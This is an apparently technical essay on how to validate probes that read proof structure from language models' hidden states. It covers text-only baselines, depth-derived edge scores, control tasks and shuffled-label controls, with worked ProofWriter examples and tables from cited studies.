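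Their problems contain facts and if-then rules about one person, with 5 to 30 adjectives and proofs of up to six steps. They first showed that BERT could in principle solve all of these problems, by constructing weights that make each layer do one step of deduction. They then trained BERT on problems from two generators. One picks facts and rules at random and computes which statements are true. The other first decides which statements are true and then picks facts and rules that fit. Both generators can produce every problem of this kind.

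A BERT trained on problems from the first generator scored 95.5% on six-step problems from that generator but only 57.3% on six-step problems from the second. The laws of logic were the same in both, so the model must have relied on regularities that held only for its training data.

The number of rules in a problem can help predict the answer. Adding a rule can make more statements provable but never fewer, so problems with more rules tend to have more true answers. In data from the first generator, 49.9% of the answers were "true" with 38 rules and 92.7% with 80. Zhang and colleagues built a balanced version of the data in which the number of rules, up to 80, no longer predicted the answer. On six-step problems from this version, the original model's accuracy dropped from 95.5% to 88.3%. A model trained on the balanced data did better on the second generator, with 68.1% instead of 57.3%,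 but was still far from solving the task.

Balancing several features at once is expensive, for a simple reason. Suppose that among problems with some feature, a share q has the rarer answer. A balanced sample can keep all of those and an equal number of the others, which is a share 2q in total. To end up with the same amount of data, one has to generate 1/(2q) times as many problems. Zhang and colleagues give three cases:

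| Problems with | Share of "true" answers | Problems to generate, relative to the original number |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times |
| 15 facts, and 2.65 to 2.75 adjectives per statement on average | 97.5% | 20 times |
| 15 facts, the same average, and 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 times |

These are lower bounds, because other combinations of the three features may be even more lopsided. There are also many more than three features, and some, such as the average number of adjectives per statement, are cues that few people would think to check.

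The same problem should arise for proofs, although Zhang and colleagues did not test it. An extra rule can open a new route to a conclusion or add a distractor, so counts of facts and rules probably carry some information about the proof. Since a researcher can't remove every such cue, it makes more sense to measure how much they reveal about the proof together, by training a text-only baseline on all of them at once. As the table shows, features that look weak separately can be strong in combination.

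For a fair comparison, the baseline should use the same training problems, kind of classifier, nodes and decoder as the probe. ProofWriter's deepest set has roughly 20 questions per theory (about 100,000 questions and fewer than 5,000 theories), so all questions about a theory should be on the same side of the split between training and test problems. Otherwise, both the probe and the baseline can gain from having been trained on the theories they are tested on. Testing on problems from a second generator, as Zhang and colleagues did, is a useful further check, since a probe that relies on accidental regularities should do worse there.

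### The text baselines in the hidden-state study

Zhong and colleagues compared their probes with text baselines. Understanding what these baselines cover requires knowing exactly what the model and probes receive.

Each node's text is added after the theory as if it were one more statement. The question is left out, so nothing in the input indicates which statement the proof is supposed to reach. The probes can therefore at best recover each statement's place among the consequences of the theory, not a trace of the model working towards a particular question.

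The depth probe predicts d̂ = **w**·**z** from a node's averaged hidden states **z**. In training, it compares two nodes u and v of the same graph where u is exactly one level deeper, and it incurs the loss

ln(1 + e^−(d̂ᵤ − d̂ᵥ))

The loss is 0.69 if the two predictions are equal, 0.13 if the deeper node's prediction is higher by 2, and 2.13 if it is lower by 2. The loss depends only on the difference between the predictions, so the probe learns to order the nodes rather than count steps.

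The distance and link probes use the absolute difference |**z**ᵤ − **z**ᵥ|, which is the same whichever node comes first. They therefore can't distinguish premise from conclusion, and the direction of every arrow has to come from the depth probe. The decoder links pairs whose predicted distance is small enough and whose predicted chance of a direct link is high enough. Zhong and colleagues report results for the cut-offs that work best at each layer, so a text-only baseline would also need to use the cut-offs that work best for it.

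The main results come from Qwen3-14B, a 40-layer open model from Alibaba. Depth, distance and link scores all rise through the early layers, peak around layer 25, and then decline slightly. Larger Qwen3 models score higher, while extra training for instructions or reasoning makes little difference. In one example, the decoder finds four of the six gold edges at layer 8, along with many false ones, and five at layer 22, with few false ones. Averaged over the test set, recall is higher than precision at every layer, so the reconstructed graphs have more false edges than missing ones.

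Zhong and colleagues' first text baseline, node-only, runs the model on the node's text without the theory. Their second, bag-of-words, replaces the hidden states with word-frequency features. On ProofWriter, node-only scores are low and hardly change from layer to layer, and bag-of-words scores are near chance. This is expected because names and adjectives in ProofWriter mean nothing outside their theory. For example, "Fiona is smart" may be a premise in one problem and a final conclusion in another.

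Both baselines were somewhat stronger on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Zhong and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to turn the worked solutions into graphs and kept only graphs with a depth of at least five. They suggest that the statements in GSM8K are easier to tell apart than those in ProofWriter, which would make surface cues more informative. The main probes also scored higher on GSM8K, probably in part because of the same cues. A higher score on more natural text therefore doesn't show that the model represents those proofs better.

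Zhong and colleagues conclude from the weak baselines that shallow features of the text can't explain their results. The comparison shows that a node's own words are not enough to explain them. But many of the cues in this section are relations between a node and the theory, and the node-only baseline can't test these because it removes the theory.

The clearest example is verbatim repetition. A premise is a sentence of the theory, so when it appears again at the end of the input, the model has already processed it once. Intermediate conclusions don't repeat a sentence of the theory, because ProofWriter's definition of a proof treats them as facts that are not in it. A probe could therefore separate premises from intermediate conclusions without any deduction by the model, if the hidden states merely register that a sentence has occurred before. Judging by the described set-up, neither text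 baseline tests for this. The node-only input leaves out the theory, and word frequencies do not record whether a whole sentence is repeated.

Checking only whether a node repeats the input text can produce a sizeable depth score. The Fiona proof has six nodes in a strict order of depth, and only "Fiona is cold" is in the theory. A predictor that puts this node lowest and ties the other five has a depth correlation of 0.65. A similar check works on the GSM8K problem that Zhong and colleagues use as an illustration, in which Ernesto is 11 and Jayden will be half his age in 3 years. Of its five nodes, the three derived ones each contain a number that is absent from the question (14, 7 or 4), and the two premises do not. Sorting the nodes by whether they contain a new number gives a correlation of 0.74.

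Repetition is unlikely to be the whole explanation, however, because it doesn't indicate the order of the derived statements. In the first version of their paper, Zhong and colleagues found that the layer with the smallest depth error comes later for deeper nodes, which a single distinction between old and new sentences would not obviously produce. Repetition also gives the wrong depth for some premises. Depth is measured relative to the final conclusion, so a fact used only in the last step of the proof counts as deep even though its sentence is in the theory. Either adding a yes-or-no feature for verbatim repetition to the text baseline or scoring the depth probe on derived statements only would show how much repetition contributes.

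The baselines also don't use the match between a rule and a pair of nodes. One could draw an arrow from "Fiona is cold" to "Fiona is green" simply because the theory has a rule with "cold" in its condition and "green" in its conclusion, without checking whether the rule's other conditions hold. On the six gold nodes of the Fiona proof, this method draws ten arrows, including all seven gold edges. The other three come from rules that lead back to earlier statements, such as "Nice people are green". The method's edge F1 is 82%.

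Some other results in the study need their own text-only baseline. Zhong and colleagues report that probes score higher on problems the model answers correctly, though the scores for the two groups overlap a lot. Problems with small theories or strong cues may be easier both to answer and to probe. If so, a text-only baseline would show the same pattern.

They also run the probes while the model writes out its reasoning, at 16 points between 0 and 8,192 generated tokens, and find that the quality of the recovered graph rises before the share of correct answers does. By then, the probe's input includes the model's own written steps. In one variant, the probes read the hidden states where the model mentions each node. A written derivation usually states premises before conclusions, so the order of mention is a strong cue to depth, and this cue is available for more nodes as the text grows.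 To show that the hidden states add information, the text baseline would have to include everything the model has written up to the same point.

### How many edges follow from depth alone

Depth and edges are separate targets for the probes, but they overlap a great deal. On the Fiona proof, someone who knew only the correct depths could link each node to the one a level deeper. That gives five edges, all correct, and misses the two long ones from "Fiona is green" to "Fiona is smart" and to "Fiona is nice". The edge F1 of 83% is about the same as for matching rules, and combining the two methods gives the exact graph:

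| Method, starting from the six gold nodes | Edges drawn | Correct | Edge F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join every pair, from shallower to deeper | 15 | 7 | 64% |
| Match pairs with rules | 10 | 7 | 82% |
| Join nodes one level apart | 5 | 5 | 83% |
| Match pairs with rules, and keep arrows from shallower to deeper | 7 | 7 | 100% |

Zhong and colleagues publish counts that extend this calculation to their whole ProofWriter test set. They sort pairs of nodes by how many levels apart they are and count how many pairs are edges:

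| Levels apart | Pairs | Edges | Share of pairs that are edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,026 | 5,425 | 90.0% |
| 2 | 4,816 | 518 | 10.8% |
| 3 | 3,575 | 365 | 10.2% |
| 4 | 2,342 | 202 | 8.6% |
| 5 | 1,145 | 88 | 7.7% |
| All | 17,904 | 6,598 | 36.9% |

Joining every pair in the table finds all 6,598 edges with a precision of 37%, for an edge F1 of 54%. The table leaves out pairs on the same level, which can't be edges, so a method that joined those too would score lower. Joining only the pairs one level apart gives a precision of 90%, a recall of 82% and an edge F1 of 86%. These scores are calculated from the published counts and are not results from the paper. They pool the edges of all graphs, so they are not directly comparable with the paper's per-graph averages.

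The high precision follows largely from the definition of depth. A node's level depends on the longest path from it to the conclusion. For every node except the conclusion, the first edge on that path leads to a node exactly one level deeper. If a proof has one node per level, as Fiona's does, every pair of nodes on neighbouring levels must be joined by an edge. Mistakes are possible only where a level has several nodes, and there are just 601 of them in the test set.

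Correct depths alone therefore yield most of the edges. An edge F1 of around 80% over gold nodes would be compatible with a model whose hidden states contain the order of the statements but nothing about which statement supports which. Real depth probes make errors, so rebuilding the graph from their predictions would score below 86%. A study can measure how far below by feeding the predicted depths to a decoder that ignores the other two probes.

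The pairs two or more levels apart are a better test of whether the link probe adds anything. Of these 11,878 pairs, 1,173 (9.9%) are edges. Depth does little to predict which ones, since the share of edges hardly varies with the number of levels between the pair. Predicting an edge for every pair gives an edge F1 of 18%, so a link probe that scored far above that would have picked up something besides depth.

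Zhong and colleagues break down the link probe's results by the number of levels, but they rescale each group so that its worst layer is 0 and its best layer is 1. They do this because the groups' shares of edges differ so much, and it shows at which layers each kind of link is easiest to read. The rescaling also hides how well the probe does, since an improvement from 10% to 12% would look the same as one from 10% to 90%. A more informative report would give unscaled scores for the long links alongside those of a baseline that matches pairs with rules. On the Fiona proof, that baseline finds both of the long links that depth misses.

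## Control tasks: could the probe have learned the answer by itself?

Text-only baselines measure how well the answers can be predicted from a problem's wording. The probe may also have memorized answers from the thousands of labelled statements it was trained on. If "Erin is rough" is an intermediate conclusion in most of the training problems, the probe can label it as one in every test problem, using the hidden states only to identify the sentence.

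A control task measures how well a probe can memorize. It has the same inputs and possible outputs as the real task, but its answers are random, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the method for probes of grammar. Control tasks are still a standard recommendation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, lists them first among its standards for probing studies.

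### Random answers for words

Hewitt and Liang built control tasks for two grammatical tasks. In part-of-speech tagging, the probe labels each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other categories. In dependency edge prediction, the probe finds each word's parent, which is the word it depends on grammatically. In "The cat sat", the parent of "The" is "cat" and the parent of "cat" is "sat".

The control task for tagging takes five steps:

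1. List every distinct word in the texts. Each distinct word is a type, however often it occurs.
2. Draw one random tag for each type, independently of all others. Common tags get drawn more often, in proportion to their frequency in the real data.
3. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence. If "cat" draws "adverb", it is an adverb everywhere.
4. Train the same kind of probe on these tags, using the same activations, and test it on new sentences.
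5. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

For edges, the possible answers depend on the length of the sentence, so a word can't have a fixed parent. Hewitt and Liang therefore assign each word type one of three behaviours at random. It attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. If "cat" is assigned "last word", its parent is "sat" in the example and whichever word comes last in any other sentence. The resulting edges don't form a tree, but this doesn't matter because each word is scored separately.

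A probe can learn the random answer for a type only if that type appears in its training data. If a fraction s of the test items have types seen in training, and a guess on the rest is right with probability c, the probe's highest expected accuracy is s + (1 − s)c. For example, if 95% of the test words were seen in training and guesses on the others are right 10% of the time, the ceiling is 95.5%.

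### Hewitt and Liang's results

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a 2018 language model that predates today's large transformers. They compared simple probes with small neural networks. The simple probe for tagging was linear, so it used weighted sums of the numbers in the hidden state. The simple probe for edges was bilinear, so it scored a pair of words by a weighted sum of products of the numbers in their hidden states. The networks in the table have one hidden layer of 1,000 units.

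| Task | Probe | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Tagging | One-layer network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Edges | Bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Edges | One-layer network | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

On tagging, the network scored only 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task but 21.6 points higher at memorizing random tags. This shows that the network could have memorized the real tags, though not that it did, so its slightly higher score is weak evidence that ELMo encodes anything beyond what the linear probe found. The linear probe also memorized a lot, so using a simple probe doesn't rule out memorization.

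Hewitt and Liang then tried several ways of limiting the probes:

- Shrinking the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity on tagging from 4.5 to 16.6 and cost 0.1 points of real accuracy.
- Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised the network's selectivity on edges from −0.7 to 6.2. Real accuracy fell from 92.3% to 90.5%.
- Training on fewer sentences helped on tagging, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a long list of random tags. On edges it cost too much real accuracy.
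- Dropout, which switches off random inputs during training, was the most popular method at the time and did not work reliably. It lowered the selectivity of both networks on tagging, although it raised that of the bilinear probe on edges from 6.6 to 16.7.
- Stopping the training early made little difference on tagging but helped the networks on edges.

(In their running text, Hewitt and Liang write 16.7 for the bilinear probe without dropout. Their table has 6.6, and 16.7 only with dropout.)

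Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's layers differently. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify in the first layer and that probes use word identity to predict tags.

The same ambiguity could affect proofs. Zhong and colleagues' scores peak around layer 25 of 40. This may be where the model represents the proof best, or it may be where a probe can most easily tell one statement from another. Running the control task at every layer would help separate these explanations, because if the second is right, the control score should peak there too.

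### From words to statements

A control task for proofs first needs a definition of "type", since all statements of a type share one random answer. There are at least three candidates:

| Type | Statements that share an answer | What the probe must recognize |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | "Erin is white" and "Gary is white" | The adjective |
| Rule template | All four rules of the Erin problem, which have the form "If someone is … then they are …" | The wording around the adjectives |
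| Whole sentence | Only exact copies of "Erin is white" | The name and the adjective |

For a control on node depth, each type gets a random depth. The example below uses adjectives as types and draws facts and conclusions as nodes, with the rules as arrows. The random draw gives depth 2 to "cold", 0 to "rough", 1 to "white" and 0 to "green":

| Statement | Depth in its proof | Control depth |
|---|---|---|
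| Erin is cold | 0 | 2 |
| Erin is rough | 1 | 0 |
| Erin is white | 2 | 1 |
| Gary is green | 0 | 0 |
| Gary is white | 1 | 1 |

"White" has two depths in the real proofs, because Erin's proof has two steps and Gary's has one, but its depth is always 1 in the control task.

Suppose a probe only looks up the depth it saw most often for each adjective in training, which was 0 for "cold" and "green", 1 for "rough" and 2 for "white". On the real task it gets every statement right except "Gary is white", so its accuracy is 80%. On the control task it gets all five right, so its selectivity is −20 points. The control task shows that this probe is at least as good at memorizing as it is at predicting depth, even though a score of 80% would look respectable in a paper.

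For a control on edges, each type is randomly assigned a way of choosing its parent, the node that its arrow leads to. The closest analogue of Hewitt and Liang's three behaviours is to attach a statement to the first fact, the last fact or the question. This suits a probe that may choose any node as the parent, but not a system like PRover, where Saha and colleagues exclude self-loops, arrows between facts and arrows from rules to facts. A probe with those restrictions could never give the control answer "first fact", so its selectivity would look higher than it should. One could instead use the first rule, the last rule and the question, and move on to the next rule whenever a rule would have to attach to itself.

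In the Erin problem, F1 might be randomly assigned "question", R1 "last rule" and R2 "first rule". The control edges are then F1 → Q, R1 → R4 and R2 → R1, while the real edges are F1 → R1, R1 → R2 and R2 → Q. Because the control edges don't form a proof, both tasks should be scored by counting correct edges individually, without a decoding step that forces the output to be a connected graph.

The link probe of Zhong and colleagues ignores direction, so the natural type for its control task is an unordered pair of adjectives. Each pair gets a random label, with links as common as in the real proofs. For example, the pair "cold" and "rough" might get the label "linked", while the pair "cold" and "white" might get "not linked".

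Even the simple depth probe of Zhong and colleagues can memorize. A weighted sum with d adjustable weights can give any values to d vectors if none of them is a linear combination of the others. Hidden states often have thousands of dimensions, and a generator may use only a few dozen adjectives. If each adjective leaves a stable trace in the hidden states, one weighted sum can assign an arbitrary depth to each adjective.

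Hou and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier to limit what the probe learns about the task. It has no weights to fit, but it memorizes the training set by storing every example. Whether this memorization helps on a control task depends on the classifier's inputs. These are only a few averaged attention weights per statement, which probably don't identify the adjectives. The classifier would then score low on a control task based on adjectives, but it might not on one based on sentence length or on the opening word "If".

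(Hou and colleagues do report a "control task", but they use the term for a comparison with an untrained model, which changes the activations and keeps the correct labels.)

### When nothing recurs

The construction fails if the types in the test problems never occurred in training. Some generators invent names for people and properties so that a model can't rely on what it already knows about them. If the names are the types and every problem has new ones, the probe has nothing to memorize, so control accuracy falls to chance and selectivity looks high whatever the probe does.

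Take a probe with a perfect memory that scores 80% on the real task, where three depths are equally common. Its selectivity depends entirely on how many types recur:

| Test statements whose type occurred in training | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | −20 |
| Half | 67% | 13 |
| None | 33% | 47 |

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) report a real case in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. They trained probes on Pythia, a family of small open language models, at 19 points during the models' training. Some of the probes predicted how common a word or a sequence of words is, and were tested only on words or sequences that were not in their training set. The score was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average and negative for anything worse. The control probes had a negative R² throughout,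 so subtracting their score made selectivity higher than the real probe's score. For single words, the real probe's R² reached 0.89 in the larger model.

This did little harm in Wang and colleagues' study, which used selectivity mainly to find out when a property became easier to read, but it would be misleading as evidence about a proof probe. A control score at chance shows that the probe didn't look up the names, but the design of the dataset already guarantees that. A linear probe and a huge network would both score at chance, so the result provides no information about the capacity of either.

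Whole sentences can cause the same problem without any invented names. With 4 names and 10 adjectives, a generator can produce 40 facts of the form "Erin is cold", but 90 rules with one condition and 360 with two, for each way of wording the rules. In a large dataset, most facts will recur but a particular rule may not, and selectivity could be higher for rules than for facts for that reason alone.

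Types can also be too coarse. In a proof with one fact and one rule, the fact has depth 0 and the rule has depth 1. If the only types are "fact" and "rule", there are four ways to assign the two depths. One is the real task, one is its reverse, and the other two give both types the same depth. All four are at least as easy as the real task, so even a perfect probe would have a selectivity of zero.

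A good type therefore recurs across problems but has many different values. When names are new in every problem, a statement's position in the theory, its length and its template still recur. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, made this kind of adjustment in a study of written reasoning. They let a model reason step by step, then copied the hidden state of one written token into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately. Only some of the copied states made the model answer correctly, and a probe had to predict which ones.

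Early states in a chain of reasoning lead to correct answers more often than late ones, so a probe could predict success fairly well just by working out a state's position. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore used position as the type and gave all states at the same position one random label. A probe's score was the chance that it ranked a random successful state above a random unsuccessful one, so guessing would score 0.5. Averaged over 25 tasks on LLaMA 3.1 8B, the real probes scored 0.836 and the control probes 0.615, a selectivity of 0.221. On Qwen 2.5 7B the scores were 0.796 and 0.599.

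The control probes scored above 0.5, so position was partly readable from the hidden states and the control had something to measure. The control also showed that one result was weak. On questions about causal judgement, the Qwen probe scored 0.524 with a selectivity of −0.021, so it did no better than a probe trained on random labels.

For proofs, a study that reports selectivity should at least state what it counts as a type and the share of test items whose type occurred in training. Readers can then work out the ceiling on the control score and judge whether a low score is informative. When there are few types, the study should also average the control score over several random draws of the control labels, because a single draw can resemble the real labels by chance.

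### Being able to memorize and gaining from it

Low or negative selectivity does not prove that the activations lack the structure. Wang and colleagues also probed for a word's depth in the grammatical tree of its sentence, the closest of their properties to node depth. Selectivity was negative in both models at all 19 points in training, because the control task was easier than the real one. The control task requires only the word's identity, which a linear probe can easily read from the hidden state, whereas a word's real depth depends on the rest of the sentence. Selectivity still rose steadily as the models trained. Wang and colleagues advise caution in interpreting such cases.

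Proof depth will probably behave the same way. The adjective in "Fiona is smart" is easy to identify, but the statement's depth depends on the whole theory. A probe could therefore have negative selectivity and still recover real information about the proof.

The control score measures how well a probe can memorize one answer per type, but a probe that memorizes well may still gain little from it on the real task. Memorizing helps with part-of-speech tags because many words nearly always have the same tag. It helps much less with proofs if the same sentence is a premise in one problem and a conclusion in another.

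The second quantity is easy to measure with a lookup table that stores the most common real answer for each type. Wang and colleagues did this for a probe that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. A table that used only the last word before the verb was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 66.9% for always guessing the more common form. A probe that scored 85% on this task might therefore have learned only which verb form usually follows each word.

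A lookup table would probably do badly on ProofWriter. The word-frequency baseline of Zhong and colleagues had access to every word of a statement and scored near chance, so memorized adjectives are unlikely to explain their main results, even if their probes turned out to have high control scores. GSM8K is less clear because the same baseline did somewhat better there.

### Two objections to control tasks

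Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case in which control tasks seemed to give the wrong verdict. Their probe has no separate classifier. They give GPT-2 a sentence and the word to be tagged, put up to 200 trainable vectors in front of the input, and read the tag from GPT-2's own prediction of the next token. They compared this prompting probe with two ordinary ones:

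| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity | Control tags, GPT-2 with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 19.8 | 7.7% |
| Two-layer network | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4 | 45.7% |
| Linear | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 | 35.8% |

The prompting probe has the lowest selectivity of the three, since it memorized 74.5% of the random tags. But when Li and colleagues gave GPT-2 random weights, the same probe scored only 13.1% on the real tags, barely more than the 12.6% from always choosing the most common tag. The network probe still scored 47.9%. This suggests that the prompting probe learned the least by itself.

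Li and colleagues traced the conflict to the assumption that only the probe can learn a control task's random tags. They found that control accuracy also depends on the model, which it should not if the assumption holds. When they removed GPT-2's trained weights, control accuracy fell for all three probes, and for the prompting probe it fell from 74.5% to 7.7%.

This is a good objection to calling the control score a measure of the probe alone, but the score is still useful. Interpreting a probe of GPT-2 requires knowing how much that probe could memorize from GPT-2's activations, and the control score of 74.5% measures this. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers had already shown that the same probe memorizes better from some activations than from others. The comparison with random weights is also open to doubt. Li and colleagues suggest that the noise in a random model may stop the prompting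 probe from working at all. If so, its low score there would show little about what it can learn in a trained model.

Their result means that selectivity is a poor way to rank different kinds of probe. It is safer to use selectivity to choose settings for one kind of probe on one model, as Hewitt and Liang did with the size of the hidden layer.

Pimentel and colleagues (2020) raised a more basic objection in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They regard a probe as a way to estimate how much information the activations contain about a property. A weak probe misses some of that information, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is. On this view, greater selectivity is no reason to prefer a less accurate probe.

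For proofs, that estimate would be little use, because any activations that preserve the text also contain the proof. Researchers want to know whether the model has already done some of the work of finding the proof, and limiting the probe is one way to test how much work is left. Barez and colleagues describe a compromise by Voita and Titov from 2020, which scores a probe by its complexity and errors together, so researchers don't have to fix a limit in advance.

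Pimentel and colleagues are still right that limiting a probe can make it miss information. On dependency edges, Hewitt and Liang's one-layer network was 3.3 points more accurate than the bilinear probe, and networks kept an advantage after tuning for selectivity. Hewitt and Liang concluded that a bilinear probe can't reach some of ELMo's information about grammar. A linear probe could miss part of a proof in the same way. It therefore seems best to report several probes of increasing capacity, each with its control score. If a larger probe gains ten points on the real task and one on the control task, the gain is hard to attribute to memorization. There is little reason to use a larger probe that gains one point on the real task and ten on the control task.

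### Selective probes that read surface cues

For proofs, high selectivity is weaker evidence than Barez and colleagues suggest. They write that it indicates that the activations genuinely encode the property in question. But a control task removes every regular connection between the inputs and the answers except the one it creates, so a probe that relies on any other connection, including a superficial cue, will fail the control task and can therefore have high selectivity.

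For example, checking for verbatim repetition in the Fiona proof gives a depth correlation of 0.65. If the control task assigns each adjective a random depth, repetition is unrelated to the answers and the correlation averages 0. A probe that uses only this cue would therefore have a selectivity of 0.65, even though it recovers nothing about the order of the derived statements.

A probe that does all the reasoning itself can also be highly selective. For example, a probe that reconstructs the text and runs the backward-chaining program on it gets every real depth right. It has no way to store random answers, so with three equally common depths it gets about a third of the control answers right. Its selectivity is therefore about 67 points, the highest possible with that control score, even though the model supplied only a copy of the text.

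Realistic probes can't run that program, but an expressive one may combine cues in a similar way. When Hewitt and Liang compared the errors of their linear probe and their neural network probe, the network probe more often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name. They suspect that it detected the final "s" and the proper name separately and combined them itself.

So a control task can rule out that a probe looked up one answer for each type, but only for the types that the researcher randomized. Surface cues require other tests, such as the text-only baseline from the previous section. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* also recommends, as standard practice, removing from the hidden states whatever the suspected cues can predict and then fitting the probe again. For proofs, these cues would include repetition, position and length. If the score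 doesn't drop, the cues can't explain it, at least in the form in which the researcher removed them. A drop is harder to interpret. Many premises are in fact at the bottom of the proof, so removing everything that repetition predicts also removes some of what a model would need to represent depth.

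## Shuffled labels and what they rule out

A shuffled-label control is a simpler way to give a probe wrong answers. The researcher permutes the gold labels among the examples, retrains the probe and checks how much of the original score is left. Golland and Fischl used this method to judge classifiers that sort medical scans into two groups, and several probing studies from 2026 include a version of it.

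### The procedure

For a probe that predicts node depth, the control has five steps:

1. Train the probe on the gold depths and score it on held-out problems.
2. Permute the depths among the training statements, leaving the hidden states as they are. F1 might get the depth of R2, and R2 a depth from another problem.
3. Retrain the same kind of probe with the same tuning, including any choice of layer or penalty.
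4. Score the new probe on the held-out problems.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, and compare the real score with the distribution of shuffled scores.

In a control task, each statement keeps the same random label from problem to problem, so memorizing the labels helps on new problems. With shuffled labels, "Erin is cold" may have depth 2 in one problem and 0 in the next. A large enough probe can still fit the training labels by memorizing each example, but this doesn't help it on new problems.

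The held-out score should therefore fall to chance for almost any probe, whatever its capacity. Even a probe that reconstructs the text and runs the backward-chaining program on it would fall to chance if trained on shuffled depths, so this result doesn't show that a probe is too simple to do the reasoning itself. Control tasks test for that, but only partly.

Studies differ in whether they retrain the classifier after permuting the data. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) distinguishes the two versions. Keeping the trained classifier and permuting only the test data shows whether that particular classifier beats chance. Retraining on each permutation tests whether any classifier learned this way would beat chance. Retraining is usually better for probes because tuning can raise a score without any real signal, and retraining repeats the tuning on each permutation.

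The most thorough shuffled-label test is in *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026), a study of what language models' hidden states contain about causal questions. For each of 1,000 permutations, it refitted the classifier and chose the regularization (the penalty on large weights) again. Mehrafarin and Konstas reused the penalty they had chosen for the real probe. This saves computation, but a control probe might have done slightly better with its own penalty.

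### What a collapse rules out

Zhong and colleagues shuffled the gold labels for depth, distance and direct links. The depth and distance correlations stayed near zero at every layer, and the F1 for links was close to that of a random decoder. The scores with the correct labels were far higher, so they can't be due to a generous metric or a probe overfitting its training labels.

The control is especially useful for the link score, because chance performance on it is well above zero. In the paper's ProofWriter test set, 36.9% of the pairs on different levels are edges, so joining half of these pairs at random would give an F1 of about 42%. A shuffled control measures this chance score directly, even for metrics where it is hard to calculate.

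A control for whole rebuilt graphs would also have to pass the shuffled probes' predictions through the decoder, because the decoder's built-in assumptions about the shape of a proof raise the score of random predictions too.

A study that reports the real probe's best layer should also compare it with the shuffled probe's best layer. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a model's answer to a medical question is correct. Their score is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. With real labels, the probes scored 0.71 to 0.77. With shuffled labels, the average over all layers was 0.488, but the best layer averaged about 0.56 across the 16 combinations of model and writing style and reached 0.622 in one of them. Using the best shuffled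 layer as the baseline would therefore shrink the gap noticeably but not close it.

The test does not justify the same paper's conclusion that the probe reads the correctness signal, "not spurious structure in the hidden states". If questions on some topics are easier, for example, a probe could predict correctness from the topic. Shuffling the labels also breaks the link between topic and correctness, so this probe's accuracy would collapse too.

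*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* describes how such a cue can arise. Researchers often take the problems for each mode of reasoning from a different dataset, so vocabulary, prompt structure and formatting perfectly predict the mode. A probe that detects the dataset scores 100% with real labels and falls to chance with shuffled ones, just as a probe that detected the reasoning would.

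If the score collapses under a plain shuffle of the labels, overfitting and a generous metric can't explain the original score, but surface cues still could. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests for these separately. It shuffles the training labels to check that the score depends on the match between labels and hidden states, and it trains another classifier on sequences of three to five characters from the input to measure how well the text alone predicts the labels.

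### Shuffling within groups

A restricted shuffle can test whether a probe relies on a particular cue. The researcher permutes labels only among items that share the cue, so the cue predicts the labels as well as before, but the labels are otherwise random. A probe that relies only on the cue keeps its score.

For a small case, take the five statements in the proofs of "Erin is white" and "Gary is white". The facts F1 and F3 have depth 0, the rules R1 and R4 have depth 1, and R2 has depth 2. A probe that registers only the word "If" would assign depth 0 to facts and depth 1 to rules, and be right about four of the five. The table compares it with a probe that gets every depth right. To keep the arithmetic short, it holds each probe's predictions fixed and averages over all possible shuffles:

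| Probe | Gold depths | Depths shuffled among all five | Depths shuffled within facts and within rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers only "If" | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Gets every depth right | 100% | 36% | 73% |

The "If" probe scores twice as high on the real labels as under the plain shuffle, but no higher than under the restricted shuffle, because both facts always have depth 0 and two of the three rules always have depth 1. The perfect probe scores higher on the real labels than under either shuffle because it identifies which rule comes last.

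The choice of shuffle determines which explanations a higher real score excludes:

| What the researcher shuffles | What stays fixed | What can't explain a score above this control |
|---|---|---|
| Labels across the dataset | How common each label is | Label frequencies and the metric's floor |
| Labels within each problem | Each problem's mix of labels | Recognizing large or deep problems |
| Labels among statements with the same position or sentence form | The relation between that cue and the label | The cue itself |
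| Edge labels among pairs with the same depth gap | The share of edges at each gap | Knowing the depths alone |
| Edges, rewired so that each node keeps its number of links | Which statements have many links | Recognizing heavily used statements |

The depth-gap shuffle matters most for claims about edges. In the ProofWriter test set of Zhong and colleagues, joining every pair one level apart gives a pooled edge F1 of 86%. Shuffling the edge labels among all pairs would lower this to 35%, going by the published counts. Shuffling them within each depth gap would leave it at exactly 86%, because 5,425 of the 6,026 pairs one level apart would still be edges. A link probe with an F1 of 80% would thus look strong against the plain shuffle but not against this one. (A probe retrained on the restricted shuffle would score below 86% if it misread some depths.)

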